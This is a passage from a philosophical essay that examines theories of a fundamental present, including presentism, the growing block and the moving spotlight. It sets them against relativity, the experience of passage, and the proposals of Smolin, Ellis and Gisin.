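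Szangolies's proposal could avoid this result if the present moment alone had an inner nature and past and future moments were bare structure. But the present would then be special because of this restriction, not because matter has an inner nature. An A-theorist who thinks that matter has no inner nature could mark the present just as well with some other property. The restriction would also mean that yesterday's toothache, if yesterday exists at all, is now a pattern of brain activity that nobody feels. And it conflicts with the argument from structure, according to which structure can't exist unless something has it.

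## What does it cost to add a fundamental present?

Giving matter an inner nature doesn't mark any moment as now, so anyone who thinks physics is missing a present has to add one directly. A-theorists have three main ways to do this, and each has an awkward consequence.

*Presentists*, for whom only the present exists, have to explain what makes it true that dinosaurs roamed the Earth. In *Temporal naturalism*, the physicist Lee Smolin (2013) defends a closely related view. He thinks reality consists of the present moment and the process by which present events bring about new ones. He accepts that statements about the past can be true even though they refer to nothing that exists.

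On the *growing block* theory, the past exists as well as the present, so dinosaurs exist and can make statements about them true. Explaining what the growth consists of is harder. C. D. Broad proposed the rough idea in 1923, and *Making sense of the growing block view* argues that nobody can restate it in a way that is both fully intelligible and more illuminating than the original.

*Moving spotlight* theorists add a moving property of presentness to the complete block universe. They have to explain what this property does, since a moment seems to have the same contents whether it is future, present or past.

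In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 27% of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the A-theory, 38% the B-theory, and 36% gave some other answer. They could choose more than one. On a separate question about which times exist, about 40% favoured eternalism, on which past, present and future are all real, 18% presentism and 17% the growing block. The survey didn't offer the moving spotlight as an answer.

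### Friday's pain and Saturday's massage

The main reason for adding a present is that we seem to experience one. *Experiencing the present* (Balashov 2015) describes having severe back pain on a Friday night and enjoying a massage the next day. A presentist can say that the pain no longer exists, and a spotlight theorist can say that pains hurt only while the spotlight is on them.

Many B-theorists believe that a person is wholly there at every moment of their life, which makes the case harder for them. The same Balashov has the pain on Friday and the pleasure on Saturday, and both days are equally real. He never feels both at once because they occur at different times, but why does he find himself on Saturday rather than Friday? Balashov argues that answering "the massage worked" or "the calendar says Saturday" takes the Saturday point of view for granted. He wants to know why he has that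 point of view and not the Friday one.

Balashov avoids the A-theory by suggesting that a person is a series of momentary stages. The Friday stage has the pain, the Saturday stage has the pleasure, and neither is aware of the other's experience. The drawback is a fragmented self, since Balashov has to be all of his stages "severally but not jointly". A B-theorist can also reject the question, as most philosophers reject Hellie's question about whose experiences are live.

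Smolin draws a stronger conclusion from experience:

1. Experiences are undeniably part of the natural world.
2. We experience moments one at a time, and can refer to the current one as "now" without knowing anything else about it.
3. A block universe contains only relations between events, so a physicist can pick out a moment in it only by describing what else is going on.
4. The block universe therefore leaves out something undeniable, and is incomplete.

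His example of such a description is the moment when a physicist named Lee Smolin is sitting at his dining room table, the clock reads 6 a.m. and the calendar reads 12 August 2013. The description might not pick out any moment, because Smolin might still have been in bed, whereas "now" can't fail in that way.

Smolin is right that "now" isn't short for a description, as the case of Perry's professor showed, but neither is "here". We also experience the world from one place at a time, and a lost walker can say "here" without knowing any coordinates. If Smolin's argument worked, a parallel argument would show that physics is incomplete without a privileged place. He could answer that moments, unlike places, really do succeed one another, but that assumes what he set out to prove. Until he has another reason, a B-theorist can say that a thought at 6 a.m. refers to 6 a.m. by occurring then, just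 as the red dot on a shopping-mall map refers to the place where it is.

Smolin also asks why we should experience the world moment by moment if it exists all at once, which he calls the "hard question of time". He points out that a Picasso sculpture doesn't consist of points in some built-in order. Hartle's robot provides part of an answer, since its main register holds a single image at each point in its life. Smolin objects that in general relativity it isn't obvious which quantities, if any, belong to a single place and time. This is a real technical problem, but it applies to places as much as times, so it doesn't support a privileged moment.

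### Would anyone notice the present moving?

Huw Price and Simon Prosser object that experience could be evidence for a moving present only if the movement made a difference to experience. But Balashov's brain is in the same state on Friday night whether or not the spotlight is there. If brain states determine what people feel, either because brain states are experiences or because some law connects the two, then Friday night feels the same to him either way.

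A spotlight theorist can deny that brain states are enough for experience, and say that an unlit pain doesn't hurt. But the unlit Balashov still winces and complains, because his nerves and muscles do what they do when the spotlight is on him. He still believes that his pain is present. The spotlight would then affect what he feels without affecting anything he says, including what he says about the passage of time.

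Presentists and growing-block theorists can also reply that a world in which time didn't pass would not contain the same brain activity. The cosmologist George Ellis, whom Cangiotti quotes, argues that if passage were an illusion, there would be nothing in which any illusion could occur. B-theorists answer that the illusion, if there is one, occurs in a brain whose states differ from one time to the next. The two sides disagree about whether a brain process must come into being or need only occupy a stretch of time.

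The evidence that people feel time passing is also less uniform than this debate assumes, as *An Empirical Investigation of Purported Passage Phenomenology* found.

### How fast does it move?

A car's speed is a distance divided by a time, but the speed of the present would have to be a time divided by a time, and the only available answer seems to be one second per second. Smolin calls this a pseudo-problem. Physicists use *proper time*, the time a clock records along its own path, without worrying that it advances at a rate of one relative to itself.

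That settles the question about speed, but the spotlight's movement is still hard to describe. The ball's rise past 15 metres is present at t = 1, and its fall past 15 metres is present at t = 3. A B-theorist agrees, but takes this to mean only that each time is simultaneous with itself. To say more, a spotlight theorist could introduce a second time dimension, *hypertime*, and say that the spotlight is at t = 1 at one point in hypertime and at t = 3 at a later one. But a graph of the spotlight's position against hypertime is another block, with no point marked as now.

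A-theorists usually respond by treating tense as basic. On this view, the ball *was* rising and *is* falling, and what this means can't be explained in tenseless terms. The position is consistent, but A-theorists then can't explain what they are adding to anyone who doesn't already accept it.

### A slicing that no experiment reveals

Because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, an A-theorist who wants one present for the whole universe has to say that one way of slicing spacetime is correct. *Out of Nowhere* (2020) points out that this adds structure that the symmetries of special relativity don't preserve, and so arguably violates the theory.

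Smolin appeals to *shape dynamics*, a reformulation of general relativity that has a preferred simultaneity across the universe but makes size relative. It makes the same predictions as Einstein's version, so Smolin can say that his view is consistent with every test of relativity, but none of those tests can support the preferred simultaneity.

Ellis lets matter choose the slicing. At each point, matter has an average motion, and following that motion gives a path through spacetime. Let τ(p) be the time that a clock on such a path would have recorded between the beginning of the universe and the point p. Then, for any value τ₀,

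the present is all the points where τ(p) = τ₀

what exists is all the points where τ(p) ≤ τ₀

In a perfectly smooth expanding universe, this present is a slice of cosmic time. Where matter is lumpy, it can include two events even though a signal could travel from one to the other. For example, gravity makes a clock at the centre of the Earth run slower than one at the surface, and over the planet's history the difference has grown to about two and a half years. The centre will not reach the surface's current value of τ for another two and a half years. Ellis's present would include today at the surface and that later day at the centre, although a signal sent from the surface today could reach the centre long before then. Cangiotti gives the mathematical condition that excludes such cases, and smooth models of the universe satisfy it. Averaging the motion of matter over much larger regions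 would help, but Gödel's objection would apply again because someone has to choose how large the regions are.

### How do we know it is now now?

In 49 BC Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and presumably believed that he was doing so in the present. On the growing block theory he is still there, in the part of the block that contains 49 BC, and seems to have the same belief. It is now false. In 2004 the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell asked how we know that we aren't in Caesar's position, with the real present thousands of years ahead of us. Miller, in *The New Growing Block Theory vs Presentism*, sets out the argument in detail. In outline:

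1. On a growing block, a moment is present only briefly and is past ever after.
2. A person's experience at that moment is the same in both cases.
3. The person should therefore consider it equally likely that they are in any one of these situations.
4. The situations in which the moment is past vastly outnumber the one in which it is present, so the person should conclude that they are almost certainly in the past.

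If a present lasts a tenth of a second, as Hartle estimated, Caesar's belief was true for one present and has been false for the roughly 650 billion since.

Bourne's *When am I?* (2002) gives an earlier version of the objection and concludes that only presentism and the B-theory avoid it. Caesar isn't mistaken on the B-theory, because his "now" refers to 49 BC, and presentism says that he no longer exists. The moving spotlight theory has the same problem as the growing block, because it also implies that Caesar still exists and wrongly believes that he is in the present.

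Step 3 needs care. A brain in a vat could have exactly my experiences, but that doesn't mean I should think it as likely as not that I am one. Jeffrey Russell (2015), in *Temporary Safety Hazards*, notes that a growing-block theorist could claim to have evidence now that will be gone once the moment is past, just as someone who feels their hands has evidence that a handless brain lacks. Miller replies that we need to divide our confidence only among situations that actually exist. Nobody has reason to think the world is full of brains in vats, but the growing block theory implies that it is full of past thinkers.

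Jeffrey Russell reaches a similar result without counting situations. He argues that someone knows something only if nobody could easily hold the same belief on the same basis and be wrong. On Broad's version of the theory, the belief that a certain moment is present becomes false almost immediately but stays in the block forever, held on the same basis. It is therefore too precarious to count as knowledge even while it is true.

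In a 2015 comment on Sanson's *Once Present, Now Past*, the philosopher Peter Forrest suggests that the whole scenario is confused. He says that describing a moment as once present and now past, as the objection does, requires a hypertime that turns out to be time itself. Caesar crosses the river in 49 BC and at no other time, and in 49 BC he was right. Fabrice Correia and Sven Rosenkranz similarly will say what people in the past did, but not what they are doing. But a theorist who insists that Caesar exists, and uses his existence to explain truths about him, can hardly object when someone asks what Caesar is like.

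### The dead past

Forrest (2004) had already given a bolder answer in *The real but dead past*, which holds that the past is real but contains no life or sentience. On his view, consciousness occurs only at the growing edge of the block, so anyone who knows they are conscious can infer they are in the present. Braddon-Mitchell objected that this fills the past with zombies.

Forbes (2015), in *The Growing Block's Past Problems*, defends Forrest. Forbes points out that a philosophical zombie walks and talks as we do, whereas people in the past do nothing. Marie Curie exists in 1898, but she isn't discovering radium there, because discovering is an activity, and a finished activity isn't going on anywhere. Consciousness depends on activities such as the supply of oxygen to the brain, so it stops when they do. On this account, whether you are conscious depends partly on what comes after you,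 since you can be conscious only if nothing does.

Heathwood (2005), in *The real price of the dead past*, had objected that treating the past as dead, meaning without consciousness, gives up the growing-block theory's main advantage over presentism. Caesar was wet when he crossed the Rubicon, and he was also conscious. A growing-block theorist wants to say that both statements are true because the crossing still exists in the block. But if the past is dead, the block contains a wet Caesar and no conscious one. The theorist then needs another way to explain why it is true that Caesar was conscious, and presentists were already struggling to provide that kind of explanation.

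Forbes answers that the past tense directs us to consider an event as it was when nothing came after it. Considered this way, Caesar is both wet and conscious, so both statements are true for the same reason, and growing-block theorists can still refer to an existing Caesar. This is a fair reply about reference, but the Caesar who exists has no thoughts or feelings. Truths about them depend on how things were when the block was smaller, and presentists also appeal to how things were. Miller turns this into a dilemma. The more the past resembles the present, the harder it is to tell which one we are in, but making the past less like the present leaves less reason to say that it exists.

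If the past is dead, the preferred slicing also determines who is conscious. Braddon-Mitchell argued that if relativity prevents us from telling where the edge of the block is, the colleague across the table may already be behind it and feel nothing. Forrest rejects this and thinks relativity supports his side. But if we can't detect the edge, his theory gives us no independent way to check who is on it.

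### Ellis's growing edge

Physicists who want to avoid these difficulties need a present that makes a physical difference. Ellis and Drossel (2019) argue in *Emergence of time* that time really passes, through the quantum collapses that make Ellis's spacetime grow. They add that the smooth, reversible change between measurements, which people often cite against the passage of time, is the exception in the real world.

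Cangiotti believes that Ellis's theory improves on Broad's because matter defines a physical surface where the block ends. But matter defines a similar surface through every moment. The surface through 49 BC still has all the features that matter gave it, and differs from the latest surface only in having more of the block after it. Caesar couldn't detect that difference, so the surface doesn't help him or us find out who is at the block's edge.

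In *Physical Time and Human Time* (2022), Ellis argues that people have agency only if the block evolves, since in a complete block the future is already determined and the mind can make no difference to it. But the future can be part of the block and still depend on what people decide. If the block contains my leaving the house tomorrow, that may be *because* I decide to leave, and if I had decided otherwise, the block would have contained something else. The future also need not be determined by the past, since a block can contain chance events.

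The same point applies to other theories in which reality grows. Causal set theory builds spacetime out of discrete events and the causal relations between them, and some versions add the events one by one. *The philosophy of causal set theory* (2023) reports that the philosophical debate centres on whether this amounts to real becoming. *Out of Nowhere* describes another reading, in which the theory consists only of complete histories, each with a probability. The mathematics is compatible with both readings, as two coin tosses illustrate. One can say that the first result comes into being, heads or tails with probability ½ each, and then the second does in the same way. One can also list four complete histories with probability ¼ each. Both descriptions predict the same results.

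### Smolin's events and Gisin's digits

Smolin's programme has changed since 2013. *The quantum mechanics of the present* (2021) defines becoming as the indefinite turning definite, and calls it wasteful to treat the past as real, because it can have no further influence. In *Views, variety and celestial spheres* (Smolin 2022), the world fundamentally consists only of events and each event's partial view of the events that led to it, without spacetime. This allows versions of the programme that respect relativity. *Quantum Spacetime Leaps* (2025), which continues this research, asks whether the present should be universal or local, and notes that events too far away for light to connect them with us contribute nothing to our sense that time flows.

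A local present avoids the preferred slicing, but every event then has its own present, and the theory doesn't determine which of them is now. Smolin hopes to find evidence in the idea that the laws of nature evolve. He suggests, for example, that a quantum system behaves as similar systems did in the past, so physicists who create a new kind of quantum state might see it depart from the usual predictions. But he concedes that a block containing everything that ever happens could also contain changing laws. Confirming that the laws change therefore wouldn't show that there is a privileged present.

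The exact temperature of a room, if there were such a thing, would have infinitely many digits. The physicist Nicolas Gisin doubts that a finite region can contain infinite information. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny differences grow, so the missing digits eventually matter. He illustrates this with a simulation of four almost identical initial states, two of which lead to a hot day and two to a cold one. If the initial state did not determine which, new information has to appear later.

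Gisin expresses this in *intuitionistic* mathematics, in which the digits of a typical number come into existence as time passes. *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025) develops the philosophical background. On this approach, a statement about the temperature in Geneva in exactly ten years is now neither true nor false.

Gisin's latest version, in *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (2026), needs no preferred slicing of spacetime. In this version, if a random device produces the digit 0, the statement "the digit is 0" is true only within the future light cone of that event and has no truth value outside it. Gisin thinks Rietdijk and Putnam wrongly assumed that a new fact would hold at once across a whole slice of the universe.

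Gisin also tentatively proposes that nature can produce only a limited number of new bits of information per second in each cubic metre. Describing 20 fully entangled particles takes about 2²⁰ numbers, or roughly a million. If that much information couldn't be produced in time, the particles might separate into two groups of ten, which need only 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048. Such a limit would refute the many-worlds interpretation and could cause serious problems for quantum computers, so experiments might eventually test it. He admits that he doesn't know when an indefinite quantity becomes definite.

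If Gisin is right, physics contains real novelty and the future is open, which Newton's laws don't allow. But like Stein's relation, his light cones specify what is settled *as of* each point in spacetime, and they do so in the same way for Caesar's crossing and the reader's breakfast, without marking either as present.

### An idle present and an idle pain

A-theorists face nearly the same choice as dualists. They can add something that has no effect, or they can revise physics. The moving spotlight and Smolin's preferred simultaneity change none of the predictions. Ellis and Gisin do propose new physics, but their theories explain events by the collapse or the new information, not by the fact that a moment is present. When a nucleus decays at t = 3 hours and a detector clicks, the decay explains the click, and adding that t = 3 hours was once the present doesn't improve the explanation.

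A-theorists can answer that only present events can cause anything, so the present isn't just one cause among others. Smolin's process, in which events produce new ones, is one such idea. The answer resembles the Russellian monist's point that physical structure needs something to have that structure, as a key needs brass as well as a shape, and it has the same limit. It may explain why there are any effects at all, but not why someone believes in an objective present, because the same brain states would lead to the same belief in a block universe.

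Epiphenomenalists can appeal to our direct acquaintance with pain, but appealing to acquaintance with the present helps A-theorists less. On Broad's theory, Caesar would report the same acquaintance with the present, and he would be wrong. On Forrest's theory, we can tell that we are present only because we are conscious, so his defence of the present relies on an assumption about experience that many physicalists and dualists would reject.

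The two additions also conflict with different parts of science. The dualist's linking laws may be complicated, but they can apply to one brain at a time and needn't involve simultaneity. A-theorists need only a single privileged moment, but to be everyone's present, it has to extend across the universe, and relativity provides no unique way to draw it. Adding a fundamental present also doesn't reduce what must be added to account for experience. Cangiotti, who is sympathetic to Ellis, grants that even a complete physics of growing spacetime would leave an explanatory gap between that growth and the time we feel passing.
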